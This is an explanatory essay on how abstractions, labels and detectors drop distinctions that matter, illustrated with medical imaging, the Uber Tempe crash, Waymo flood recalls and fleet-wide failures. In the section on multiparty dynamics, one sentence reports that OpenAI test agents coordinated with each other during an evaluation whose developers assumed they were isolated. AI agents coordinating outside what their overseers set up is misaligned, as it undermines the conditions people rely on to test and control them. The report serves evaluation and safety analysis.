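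An upper bound limits only the worst case, and the losses in experiments by Abel and colleagues were often smaller. In a grid with mines, merging caused almost no loss. In a simulated taxi problem with 626 states, where the system collects and delivers passengers, the merged model kept its full value until ε reached about 0.025, and then performance fell sharply. They attribute the drop to merging having removed a fact that the taxi needed to complete the job, without which it received no reward. The random problem had many policies that were almost as good as the best, so its value declined smoothly. The bound could not have predicted where the taxi's performance would drop, because at γ = 0.95, the setting in these experiments, it already allows a total loss of value at ε = 0.025.

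To merge states by their optimal values, designers need to know those values, and Abel and colleagues obtained them by solving each problem first. Rule 1 needs only the rewards and transitions, which are easier to estimate. But their bound on the value lost under an approximate version of rule 1 is much weaker, partly because it grows with the number of states. For 1,000 states, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the bound is about 18,000, although the largest possible loss is 10.

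### A merge that is safe in one place

Checking any of these rules requires knowing the environment's rewards and transitions as well as φ. Even the colour of a pedestrian's coat can affect how a car should drive, for example when a fluorescent yellow coat helps show that the wearer is directing traffic.

Changes in how often the merged states occur can matter as much. Suppose a long gap to the car ahead always carries a penalty of 1 for delay, while a normal gap carries no penalty on water and an average penalty of 30 on ice, given the chance of a crash. In a mild city where 2% of "wet" roads are icy, the normal gap has an average penalty of 0.6, so a planner that receives only the label will keep it. If the planner does the same in a mountain town where 10% are icy, the average penalty rises to 3, and the long gap would be better. A planner that could tell ice from water would have an average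 penalty of only 0.1 there, because it would leave a long gap only on ice.

Abstractions of cause and effect have the same weakness. Total cholesterol, for example, combines two kinds that have opposite associations with heart disease, so raising it has no definite effect unless the kind is specified. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras, 2026) uses a consistency condition for such cases, under which intervening in the detailed model and then simplifying the result should give the same probabilities as simplifying first and then making the corresponding intervention in the simple model.

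Existing methods learn abstractions in one fixed environment, so the abstractions may fail when it changes. A stricter condition would require an abstraction to be consistent in every possible environment, but nobody could collect the data to learn one. Felekis and colleagues instead minimise the worst error over all environments within a chosen distance of the data. In their tests, the resulting abstractions were more robust to shifts than those from earlier methods. Designers still have to choose the distance, and it is hard to predict from one hospital's or city's data how different the next one will be.

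### Why a learner has to merge

*The Big World Hypothesis and its Ramifications for Artificial Intelligence* (Javed and Sutton, 2024) sets out the hypothesis that in many problems the world is far larger than the learner, so the learner has to rely on approximations. This is a reason to think that a representation cannot keep every distinction that might matter.

A learner with m bits of memory has 2^m possible internal states. If specifying the state of the rest of the world takes just ten bits more than m, there are on average 1,024 world states for each internal state, so the learner cannot represent every world state separately. The problem is worse when the world contains other learners. For example, two cars with identical computers cannot each store the full contents of the other's memory and still have memory left to represent the road.

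In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025), Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues formalised the idea by placing the learner inside its environment. They treat the world as something like Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of cells in which each cell changes according to its neighbours, and the learner as a finite patch of that grid. Events elsewhere in the grid can affect the patch only through its boundary. They prove that such a learner is equivalent to one facing a partially observable problem with infinitely many states, and that there is always some behaviour it is too small to produce.

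Lewandowski and colleagues also prove that a learner in this setting does worse if it stops learning, but the proof covers only learners that pursue a particular goal, which they call interactivity. Roughly, a learner scores high on interactivity if its future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past. In their practical version of the measure, a learner whose predictions stop changing scores zero by construction. The result therefore doesn't apply to a product with frozen software and a different goal, such as a car that is meant to avoid collisions.

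The counting argument shows that a learner must merge some states, but merging can be harmless, as it was in the grid whose width made no difference. A thermostat works well while ignoring nearly everything in the house. The structure that matters for a task may be small enough to represent, however large the world is.

Merging also makes learning useful. A greyscale image of a million pixels with 256 levels each can take 256^1,000,000 forms, and a car will almost certainly never receive the same one twice. A learner that kept every image separate could not apply its experience to the next one. *A Theory of State Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning*, an outline of doctoral research, calls abstraction essential to generalising from experience and exploring efficiently.

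This is a good answer to the view that abstraction is a defect, but designers cannot use it to work out which differences are safe to lose. In the taxi problem, a small increase in ε removed a fact that the task required, and the researchers could find the safe range only because they had already solved the problem.

### How large an accurate abstraction must be

Some engineers want an abstraction that closely follows a system's whole motion so that they can check its safety by computer. They divide the continuous state space into a finite number of cells and allow a move from one cell to another if any state in the first can lead to a state in the second. The finite model includes every path the real system can take, along with some it cannot. If the cells are large, the extra paths soon spread over the whole space, and the check cannot show whether the real system is safe.

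In the simplest scheme, the engineer cuts each dimension into 100 slices, which gives a million cells for three dimensions and 10²⁴ for twelve, too many for any computer to list. A cleverer division might need fewer cells, but for decades nobody had a formal result on how many fewer. Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer (2025), in *An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits*, derived a limit that applies to every possible division.

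Their method treats an abstraction as a form of lossy compression, as in a JPEG image. The cell that contains the starting state is the compressed message, and the set of paths that the finite model allows from that cell is the reconstruction. They measure the error for each real path as the largest squared distance to any path in that set, divided by the number of time steps, and average it over starting states. Information theory gives a lower limit on this average error for a given number of cells.

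For a fixed accuracy and time span, the minimum number of cells grows exponentially with the dimension. A simplified version of the geometry shows why. A ball of radius r in n dimensions has a volume proportional to rⁿ, so halving the radius divides the volume by 2ⁿ, and covering the same region takes at least about 2ⁿ times as many balls. Halving the distance error therefore multiplies the minimum number of cells by 8 in three dimensions and by 4,096 in twelve.

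The number of cells needed also depends on how the system moves. Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer work through the doubling map, which takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it and drops the whole-number part. A small uncertainty about the starting number doubles at each step, so keeping the same average error for one more step takes almost twice as many cells. In a stable system, where every path settles towards the same point, a small uncertainty shrinks, so a modest number of cells can stay accurate for a long time. This supports the objection that the relevant structure is sometimes small.

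In a three-dimensional example, ordinary grids produced errors about 100 times the theoretical minimum. Better divisions might close part of that gap, or the minimum might be too low for that system. The theory also covers only deterministic systems without outside inputs, so it does not directly apply to a car that steers and brakes among other drivers.

A more basic limitation is that Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer measure accuracy in every dimension of the state. An abstraction that keeps only what a particular decision needs can be far smaller. Designers of learned systems rely on these smaller abstractions, which they usually get from labels and training data without proving that nothing important is missing.

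### What labels and training leave out

Designers explicitly decide some of what a representation leaves out when they set the image resolution, the number of frames that the software keeps and the list of labels. Training determines more of it, in ways that nobody writes down. If two images carry the same label, the loss function does not directly reward the network for representing them differently. The loss is also an average, so rare cases have little influence on it. If a rare type of tumour accounts for 2% of the cancers in a dataset, a classifier that misses half of those tumours loses only one percentage point of its overall detection rate.

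Medical researchers call the resulting problem hidden stratification. A broad label covers several groups of patients, and a good average conceals poor performance on one of them. The name comes from Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. One of their cases concerned pneumothorax, a lung collapse caused by air between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. The drain is visible on an X-ray, but a large public collection of chest X-rays labelled both treated and untreated patients "pneumothorax".

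A radiologist marked which of the positive test images contained a drain, and the researchers then scored an existing type of classifier on each group by the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen positive image a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classifier scored 0.87 overall, 0.94 on patients with a drain and 0.77 on patients without one, who most needed somebody to notice the condition.

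If the negative images stay the same, the overall score is the average of the group scores, weighted by group size. The same classifier would score about 0.92 on a test set in which nine out of ten positive patients had a drain, and 0.77 in an emergency department where no positive patients had one yet.

These scores do not prove that the classifier relied on the drain, because patients with a drain may also have had larger collapses, which are easier to detect. A later study, *Impact of Confounding Thoracic Tubes and Pleural Dehiscence Extent on Artificial Intelligence Pneumothorax Detection in Chest Radiographs* (Rueckel et al., 2020), examined both explanations using more than 6,000 X-rays annotated for tubes and for the size of the collapse. Both factors affected the performance of the algorithms tested, so the drain seems to be only part of the explanation.

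Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared several ways of finding such subgroups. Experts can write a fuller list of subgroups and label the test images with them. This is thorough but expensive, and it misses any subgroup the experts don't think of. Someone can also look through the errors for a pattern, but has to recognise it. Finally, a computer can cluster the images and compare error rates between clusters, but the clusters may not be medically meaningful.

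The clustering idea led to a partial remedy. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, observed that networks trained on broad labels often still separate the narrower groups in their internal features, even though the final classification discards the difference. Their method clusters those features, treats the clusters as approximate subgroups and trains again with emphasis on the worst-performing group. It raised accuracy on the worst group by up to 22 percentage points without subgroup labels. However, it can only recover differences that remain in the features, and a very rare group may not form its own cluster.

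### Tracing a failure to a lost distinction

Searching through errors is harder when many steps lie between the lost distinction and the bad outcome. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) analyses this problem in processes such as chip manufacturing and the step-by-step reasoning of language models. If a factory grades each wafer after every stage only as good, marginal or defective, wafers with the same grade can still differ in ways that affect later stages. Wafers that left an early stage with different grades therefore gradually become harder to tell apart. This would happen even if the physics were deterministic, because each grade covers wafers that differ.

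In Emadi's model, at most a fraction η of the statistical signal survives each stage. In simplified form, tests on n finished wafers can reveal a fault k stages back only if n × Δ² × ηᵏ is at least about 1, where Δ² is the original strength of the signal. With 10,000 wafers, Δ² = 0.2 and η = 0.85, the limit is about 47 stages, so final tests alone cannot reliably identify a fault at the start of a 50-stage line. If η is 0.9, the limit is about 72 stages and final tests are enough. An inspection partway through restores the signal. The formula assumes that the next grade depends only on the current grade and action, a simplification that a factory would have to check against its records.

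Detailed intermediate records allowed investigators to explain the death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. A test car operated by Uber struck a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The car was travelling at roughly 43 mph, so it was then more than 100 metres from her. It needed about 27 metres to stop, according to the stopping-distance formula with a friction coefficient of 0.7 for dry asphalt.

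The software's classification of her switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", but was never "pedestrian". The Board found that the software's design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The software usually expected a vehicle or bicycle to continue along its lane, and it treated an "other" object as stationary. It did not predict that she would walk into the car's path until it was too late.

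Another design choice made the problem worse. Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It therefore ignored her steady movement across the road, even though the sensors had supplied plenty of positions from which to estimate her velocity.

The abstraction was one of several causes. The Board found that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and it also criticised Uber's safety management. The software recognised a dangerous situation 1.2 seconds before the impact, but it delayed its response for a second to avoid braking for false alarms.

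Uber later changed the software and ran the recorded sensor data through the new version. The company told the Board that the new version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began to brake more than 4 seconds before it. If that is right, the old sensors had collected enough data to avoid the collision. But the engineers already knew about this crossing when they changed the software, so the test is weak evidence of how the car would have handled a different crossing.

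## Situations that nobody listed

After the crash in Tempe, Uber's engineers could allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Designers without such an example can still estimate how often unlisted situations will occur, try to detect them, and decide in advance how the system should respond.

### Uncertain and unaware

An observer who is uncertain about a possibility can give it a probability, but an observer who is unaware of it can't, because they haven't thought of it. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives the example of a man who orders a house without foreseeing that city regulations will forbid the driveway he has planned. If he thought such a rule was 10% likely, he could phone the planning office, but he has no reason to call about a rule that hasn't occurred to him.

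Economists usually model knowledge with a set of states, Ω, and treat an event E as the set of states in which it is true. K(E) is the set of states in which a person knows E, and U(E) the set in which the person is unaware of E. Dekel and colleagues propose three axioms:

- Someone who is unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that they do not know it.
- Nobody ever knows that they are unaware of a specific event E.
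- Someone who is unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of E.

Together, the axioms rule out unawareness in any model where people know all tautologies, meaning statements that are true in every state, even though each axiom sounds harmless by itself. Suppose somebody is unaware of E. By the third axiom they are unaware of U(E), so by the first they do not know that they do not know U(E). But the second axiom implies that nobody knows U(E) in any state. "I do not know U(E)" is therefore a tautology, so they do know it, which is a contradiction.

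Dekel and colleagues conclude that the standard model gives people a better understanding of the set of states than an unaware person can have. Some philosophers dispute the scope of this result, arguing that awareness has several meanings and that standard models can represent some of them. *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) avoids the contradiction with a more general model, which uses several sets of states with richer or poorer vocabularies. An economist can then describe the homeowner's limited view from a richer set that includes planning rules, but designers cannot describe their own gaps this way because they would need the richer set first.

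Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) is the classic account of decisions under uncertainty. Savage recognised that his theory, applied literally, would require people to consider every consequence of every plan for the rest of their lives, in what he called the grand world. In practice they use small worlds, in which each state stands for many grand-world states. In his example, a cook deciding whether to break a sixth egg into a bowl with five good ones considers only whether the egg is good or rotten. Those two states cover every possible egg, but neither specifies whether the bowl is cracked. Savage had no general rule for choosing an adequate small world and left the choice to judgement and experience.

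Artificial intelligence researchers encountered the same difficulty when they wrote rules for actions. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, called it the qualification problem. A rule that a person can cross a river in a rowing boat holds only if the boat has oars, the oars are unbroken, they fit the rowlocks, the boat does not leak, and so on without end. His remedy, circumscription, lets a program assume that nothing prevents an action unless its stored facts imply an obstacle. The program can change its conclusion if it later learns of a leak, but it can learn only of obstacles that its vocabulary can express.

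### Reserving probability for "something else"

The probabilities in a belief state add up to 1 over the listed states, so a state that nobody listed gets no probability. An observation that fits none of the listed states well does not reveal the omission either, because the update rescales the probabilities to add up to 1 again and keeps only their ratios.

Suppose a car's camera records a dark, smooth strip across the road with branches on it, and the software lists two equally likely explanations, wet asphalt and fresh asphalt. The image has a probability of 1 in 1,000 if the asphalt is wet and 1 in 10,000 if it is fresh. Updating on the image raises the probability of wet asphalt from 0.5 to 0.91, even though that explanation fits the image badly and the strip could be a flood, which is not on the list.

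Designers can add a residual category, "something else". If they give it a prior probability of 1% and assume that an unlisted situation would produce such an image 5% of the time, its probability rises to 48%. If they assume 0.5% instead, it rises only to 8%. They cannot measure the prior or the image rate directly, because the category has no examples by definition.

A residual category can make a system slow down or ask a person for help, but it provides no prediction of what will happen next, so the designers have to choose a response that is acceptable in nearly any situation. Even stopping, the obvious choice for a car, can cause problems. Stalled robotaxis contributed to gridlock during widespread power outages in San Francisco in December 2025. According to Waymo, as reported by SFist, many cars had asked for confirmation at once at junctions without working signals and had overwhelmed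 the staff who answer such requests. Waymo had planned for cars to ask, so this was not an unlisted situation, but it shows that a response that suits one car can fail when the same condition affects a whole fleet.

### Estimating what has not turned up yet

Past observations can inform the prior probability of "something else". During his wartime codebreaking, Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how much remains unseen, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations.

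Engineers can estimate the chance that the next trip will involve a new kind of situation by treating each recorded trip in turn as if it were the next one. Suppose they sort 10,000 trips into kinds of situation, one kind per trip, and 40 kinds occur exactly once. If they remove one trip at random, the chance that its kind does not appear among the remaining 9,999 is 40 in 10,000, or 0.4%. That is also a good estimate for the next trip.

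The algebra confirms this. Suppose a kind has probability p on each trip. The chance that it is absent from n trips and then turns up on the next is

p(1 − p)ⁿ

The chance that it occurs exactly once in n trips is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n gives

p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

Summing the two expressions over all kinds gives the expected share of unseen kinds and the expected value of the estimate. The exponents differ by one, so the sums differ by less than 1/n. The engineers don't need to know p or how many kinds exist.

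Waymo provides over half a million trips a week, according to a company statement in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). At 0.4%, about 2,000 of those trips would be of kinds missing from the engineers' 10,000. The 0.4% is a share of trips, not of kinds, so many of the 2,000 could be of the same few kinds. The statistician Anne Chao (1984) derived an estimate of the minimum number of unseen kinds, which is the square of the number of kinds seen once, divided by twice the number seen exactly twice. If 10 kinds occurred twice, that gives 40²/20, or at least about 80 unseen kinds.

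With those figures, a standard large-sample approximation gives the 0.4% estimate a standard error of √(40 + 2 × 10)/10,000, or about 0.08 percentage points, and a 95% interval from about 0.25% to 0.55%. David McAllester and Robert Schapire proved a bound in 2000 that holds however common or rare the kinds are, but it is far looser. For 10,000 trips, it guarantees with 95% confidence only that the unseen share is below about 10%.

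All of these calculations assume that trips are independent and that conditions stay the same. Ten thousand trips in a dry summer are poor evidence about winter storms. Clustering also makes the estimate too low. If 30 cars run into the first flood on the same afternoon, flooding appears in the records 30 times, so it isn't counted among the kinds of situation seen only once, even though no car had encountered it before that day. Counting storms instead of trips would help, but would leave a much smaller sample.

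The other weakness is that the estimate depends on what engineers count as a kind. It is 100% if they separate trips by every detail, because every trip is then unique, and zero if they put all trips into one kind. Less extreme choices also matter. Waymo recalled its cars in November 2026 because they drove into closed freeway lanes, and Engadget notes a similar recall earlier that year over freeway construction zones. The November failures would count as a new kind only if engineers had separated closed lanes from construction zones.

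The estimate also does not distinguish harmless novelties from dangerous ones, so it cannot replace an upper bound on the failure rate calculated from failure-free tests.

### What a detector of unfamiliar inputs measures

Designers can add a detector to a car to flag new situations as they arise, which an estimate of their frequency cannot do. The detector gives each input a score and raises an alarm if the score crosses a threshold. Researchers call this task out-of-distribution detection, because it aims to identify inputs from a different distribution than the training data.

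One common score is the classifier's highest class probability. A classifier calculates a number for each class and converts these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1, so this score has the same problem as a belief state over a fixed list. If a network trained on cats and dogs is given a picture of an aeroplane and calculates 6 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", it gives "cat" a probability of 0.993. Another type of score uses the network's internal features, the numbers it computes just before the final classification, and measures how far they are from the features of the training images.

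Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither class probability nor feature distance measures whether an input is out of distribution. A low class probability means the classifier cannot choose between its classes, which also happens with a blurred picture of a cat. A large distance means the features are unusual, but a network learns only features that help separate its training classes. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Its training had not required it to tell dogs from cats, and a standard distance score separated the dogs from familiar images with an area under the ROC curve of 0.537, barely better than chance.

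The problem persists in larger networks. The paper tests four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each network, a linear classifier was trained on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. Even with the unfamiliar examples, which a real detector would not have, the classifier could not fully separate the harder sets. The paper calls the remaining error irreducible for any method based on those features. That is slightly too strong, because a more flexible classifier might do better.

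Li and colleagues also found that using only the most informative features raised the distance score's performance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best features for one set of unfamiliar images worked worse on other sets, so designers would have to know what kind of novelty to expect. They conclude that larger models, more data and training on sample outliers do not remove the basic mismatch.

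Even a good detector of new situations produces mostly false alarms when those situations are rare. Suppose it flags 95% of trips of a new kind and 5% of familiar ones, and 0.4% of trips are of a new kind. Only about 7% of its alarms will be correct, and a fleet making half a million trips a week will get roughly 25,000 false alarms in that time. The detector could be worse than none if each alarm stops a car, but false alarms do little harm if the car only increases its distance from the vehicle ahead.

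### When detection is possible at all

These failures might be due to flaws in current methods, so theorists have asked when any method could succeed. The learner receives examples only from the familiar distribution and must later distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024), which builds on a 2022 paper by Fang and others, gives a necessary condition for learning to do this and proves that such learning is impossible in several settings. The paper adds that some assumptions behind these impossibility theorems may not hold in practice.

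Perfect detection of unfamiliar inputs is impossible if the same input can come from either the familiar or the unfamiliar distribution. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves that it can be impossible even if the two distributions never overlap. Any finite set of examples is consistent with infinitely many boundaries between familiar and unfamiliar, and no single detector does well for all of them.

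A detector can reliably identify unfamiliar inputs if every one is more than a fixed distance τ from every familiar input. It accepts inputs within τ of a training example and rejects the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and with enough examples it rarely rejects a familiar one. If the familiar inputs also occupy a region of limited size, designers can calculate in advance how many examples they need. That number can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, as does the number of cells in a finite abstraction.

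Garov and Chaudhuri show that some other conditions also make detection possible, such as non-overlapping distributions where the probability density of one changes smoothly. They suggest that practical detectors may do well on benchmarks because the benchmark data have such properties. Wet roads and flooded roads have no gap between them, as cats and aeroplanes plausibly do, because water can have any depth from a thin film to a metre. There will therefore be no clear boundary at the depth where driving on becomes dangerous, even for a car that has driven through thousands of puddles.

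### Learning from persistent errors

A system that misses a new situation at first can still infer that its model lacks some variable if its predictions keep failing in a regular way, even before anyone can name the variable. Astronomers did this in the 1840s, when Uranus kept departing from its calculated path. Urbain Le Verrier worked out where an unseen planet would have to be to explain the departures, and observers found Neptune close to that position in 1846. This is a serious objection to the view that an observer cannot learn about anything outside its list.

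The errors show that something is missing, but they often don't show what. Le Verrier later proposed another unseen planet to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit, and astronomers searched for it but never found it. The fault was in Newton's theory of gravity, and Einstein's theory accounted for the irregularity in 1915.

Machines can do part of this inference. In *How a minimal learning agent can infer the existence of unobserved variables*, Ried, Eva and colleagues (2019) built a program that learns about 27 objects, which it receives only as numbers. It predicts the results of six experiments, such as hanging an object from a spring or passing it near a compass. The results depend on mass, charge and size, each with three possible values, but the program isn't told this. Over five million rounds of prediction and reward, it is meant to discover these three variables as well as the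 right answers. Ried and colleagues report that programs that had identified such variables coped better with new experiences.

This only partly supports the objection. The number of each object fully determines every result, and the program starts with a complete list of the possible results. It discovers structure behind those results but does not discover a result that was missing from the list.

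The other limitation is that engineers usually need repeated failures to identify a missing variable. If a car brakes badly on many cold mornings, they can look for what those mornings have in common and may discover ice. If the failures show no pattern in anything the engineers record, they cannot tell whether a variable is missing or the car was unlucky. A single flood can also destroy a car before there is a second error to compare. A fleet helps because engineers can learn from one car's accident and change the software in all the others.

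### Known and unknown scenarios

Car makers have a standard for organising this work. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm that occurs although nothing has broken, because the intended design is inadequate for some situation. It divides scenarios into four classes:

- known and not hazardous, such as light rain that the car handles well;
- known and hazardous, such as ice that the software labels "wet";
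- unknown and hazardous, such as a lorry carrying traffic lights before anyone had recorded one;
- unknown and not hazardous, such as a strange costume on a pedestrian whom the car would avoid anyway.

Engineers can respond to known hazards by improving the design or restricting where and when the car operates. Before they can do the same for unknown hazards, they have to search for them using varied road tests, simulation and records from cars in service. The aim is to make the sets of known and unknown hazardous scenarios both small enough that the remaining risk is acceptable.

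Engineers cannot directly measure the size of the class of unknown hazardous situations, and a Good–Turing estimate does not separate hazardous unknowns from harmless ones. Whether a situation is known also depends on the observer. A flash flood is familiar to meteorologists but may be unknown to the designers of a car.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio, Texas, reached a flooded section of a 40 mph road. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The water carried it away, and crews recovered it four days later (WPXI, *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads*, 2026). Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles.

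If the car detected the water, its designers had already listed flooding as a situation. The software had some category for water that might be impassable, and on faster roads it responded by slowing down but not necessarily stopping. Using one response for water of any depth suggests that the designers had listed the situation too coarsely. WPXI also reports that another empty Waymo had to be rescued from high water in San Antonio on 4 April, so by 20 April flooding was a known hazard in the terms of ISO 21448.

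Waymo left the description of the cause blank in its filing, so other explanations remain possible. The sensors may have been unable to measure the depth, since muddy water can look the same at 10 centimetres and at a metre. Or the software may have represented the danger adequately but accepted too much risk. SFist speculates that Waymo had overcorrected after earlier cars stopped in traffic at small puddles. If so, the designers set the threshold for acceptable risk too high, and a longer list of situations would not have helped.

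On the day of the accident, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to restrict driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. This is a standard response to a known hazard, and it took effect much faster than a redesign could have. But it required Waymo to predict floods rather than recognise them.

The prediction failed a month later. On 20 May, a downpour in Atlanta trapped an empty Waymo before the National Weather Service had issued a flood alert and before Waymo's other triggers had taken effect, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*. By 25 May, Waymo had suspended service in six US cities, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026).

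A passenger's experience in Atlanta suggests that detection was also unreliable. AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) describes how her car got stuck three times on one journey. It pulled over into a flooded church car park, drove into a flooded road at normal speed, and later chose the deeper of two lanes under a bridge, although other cars were getting through more easily in the shallower one. The second incident does not fit the explanation that the car recognised the flood but responded too weakly. In the third, the movement of the other cars was evidence of the water's depth, but the software either did not use it or gave it too little weight.

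The recall therefore involves more than one kind of gap. The April accident is best explained by a category that was too coarse or a response that was too lenient. In May, the weak point was the restriction, which depended on warning signs appearing before the flood. It is not publicly known whether Waymo's engineers overlooked the possibility of a flood without warning or considered it and judged it too rare.

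Flooding returned in November. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reported that several cars had caused traffic jams because they could not navigate flooded streets. The traffic jams alone do not show that the April fault persisted, since a car that correctly stops at deep water also blocks the road.

A burst water main can flood a street in clear weather, so a restriction based on weather would not keep cars off that street. AJC asked Waymo how a car would respond to such a flood, and the company did not answer. Even if people have anticipated this kind of flood, a car would still have to recognise the water when it got there.

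## Emergent behaviour among interacting systems

Some failures arise only when many systems interact, even though each system may respond much as its designers intended. During San Francisco's power outage in December 2025, for example, Waymo's cars sent so many requests for remote help that a backlog formed, and the cars contributed to a traffic jam.

### Three meanings of emergence

Such joint behaviour is usually called "emergence", but the word has several meanings. The philosopher Mark Bedau, in *Weak Emergence* (1997), considers a system whose parts change according to a fixed rule. He calls a large-scale property of the system weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rule, the starting state and anything that later enters from outside, but only by simulation, applying the rule one step at a time.

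His main example is Conway's Game of Life, the grid of cells used earlier as a model of a big world. At each step, a dead cell becomes live if exactly three of its eight neighbours are live, and a live cell survives if two or three are. Some patterns are easy to predict. A "glider" of five live cells moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so after 1,000 steps it will be 250 cells away. Another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, grows irregularly and produces gliders. Nobody knows a shortcut for working out whether it will grow forever, but running the rule shows that it settles down after 1,103 steps.

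Bedau regards this as a fact about the system rather than a result of human ignorance, since even a calculator with unlimited power would have to go through the steps. He contrasts weak emergence with strong emergence, in which the whole has causal powers that its parts cannot explain. He finds strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic" and of little use to science.

Engineers often use the term "emergent behaviour" more broadly. Ailane, Knieke and Rausch (2022), in *How to Extend the Abstraction Refinement Model for Systems with Emergent Behavior?*, define it as behaviour that nobody specified during development but that appears in operation, which also covers an ordinary bug in a single component. They start from a method where each stage of development, from requirements to design to code, may only narrow the behaviour that the previous stage allowed. If every stage obeys this rule, the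 finished system can do nothing that the requirements exclude. Real systems still do unspecified things, so Ailane and colleagues conclude that the models behind them were incomplete. What the models omit can lie outside the code, in the hardware or the surroundings.

In research on language models, "emergence" usually refers to abilities that appear suddenly as models grow. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, give the example of GPT-3, which in 2020 could learn a new task from a few demonstrations although it was structured much like smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from the choice of metric. For example, if a test counts a ten-digit answer as correct only when every digit is right, and errors are independent, a model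 whose accuracy per digit rises from 50% to 80%, 90% and 99% will score 0.1%, 11%, 35% and 90%. The score seems to jump even though the underlying skill improved steadily.

It remains disputed whether sudden gains in language models' abilities are artefacts of the metrics used to measure them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found tasks on which performance stayed at chance until the model's training loss fell below a threshold, even with continuous metrics. An all-or-nothing metric can also be the relevant one, because a sum with nine correct digits out of ten is still wrong.

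This section uses "emergent behaviour" in the engineers' sense, but only for behaviour that arises from interaction among parts and their environment. It does not cover abilities that appear with scale. The San Francisco backlog is emergent in this sense, but probably not weakly emergent, because simple arithmetic can predict a backlog without following every car. This distinction matters when judging whether better simulation could prevent such failures.

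### What a model of independent parts leaves out

Designers often study one system at a time and treat everything else as background. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, observes that models often reduce the behaviour of other agents to noise. This merges states that lead to different outcomes, such as "the other cars are working normally" and "all the other cars are waiting for help".

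In a hypothetical fleet of 10,000 cars, each car has a 0.15% chance of requesting help in any minute, so the fleet sends 15 requests a minute on average, and the staff can answer 40. If the requests are independent, more than 40 will arrive in a minute only about once in 80 years. But if a power outage raises every car's chance to 0.6%, the average becomes 60, and the staff fall behind immediately. An engineer who records only how often each car requests help will badly underestimate the risk of overload, even with the correct average.

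Manheim calls one version of this problem accidental steering. Several agents each push a system in a direction that is harmless or useful on a small scale but becomes harmful beyond a threshold that they can cross only together. A test with one agent will therefore not produce the failure, however thorough it is.

A model of a system can also leave out a channel through which the system's parts affect each other. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI test agents had coordinated with each other in July. Their developers had wrongly assumed, as one of the test's conditions, that the agents were isolated from one another.

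### A power outage and a queue

The San Francisco outage is a well-documented case of a shared condition. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of the city. Waymo (2026) reported to the state regulator that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area at some time between noon and 11 pm. The cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer.

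This worked for several hours. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual volume, and answers took longer. Some cars stood still at junctions while they waited. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

Over the whole period, the fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the county transportation authority, SFCTA, both report about 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this seems to confuse stops with cars. A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars had entered the area, so some stopped more than once. Waymo adds that some stops were due to congestion or other drivers rather than dark signals. In over 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself.

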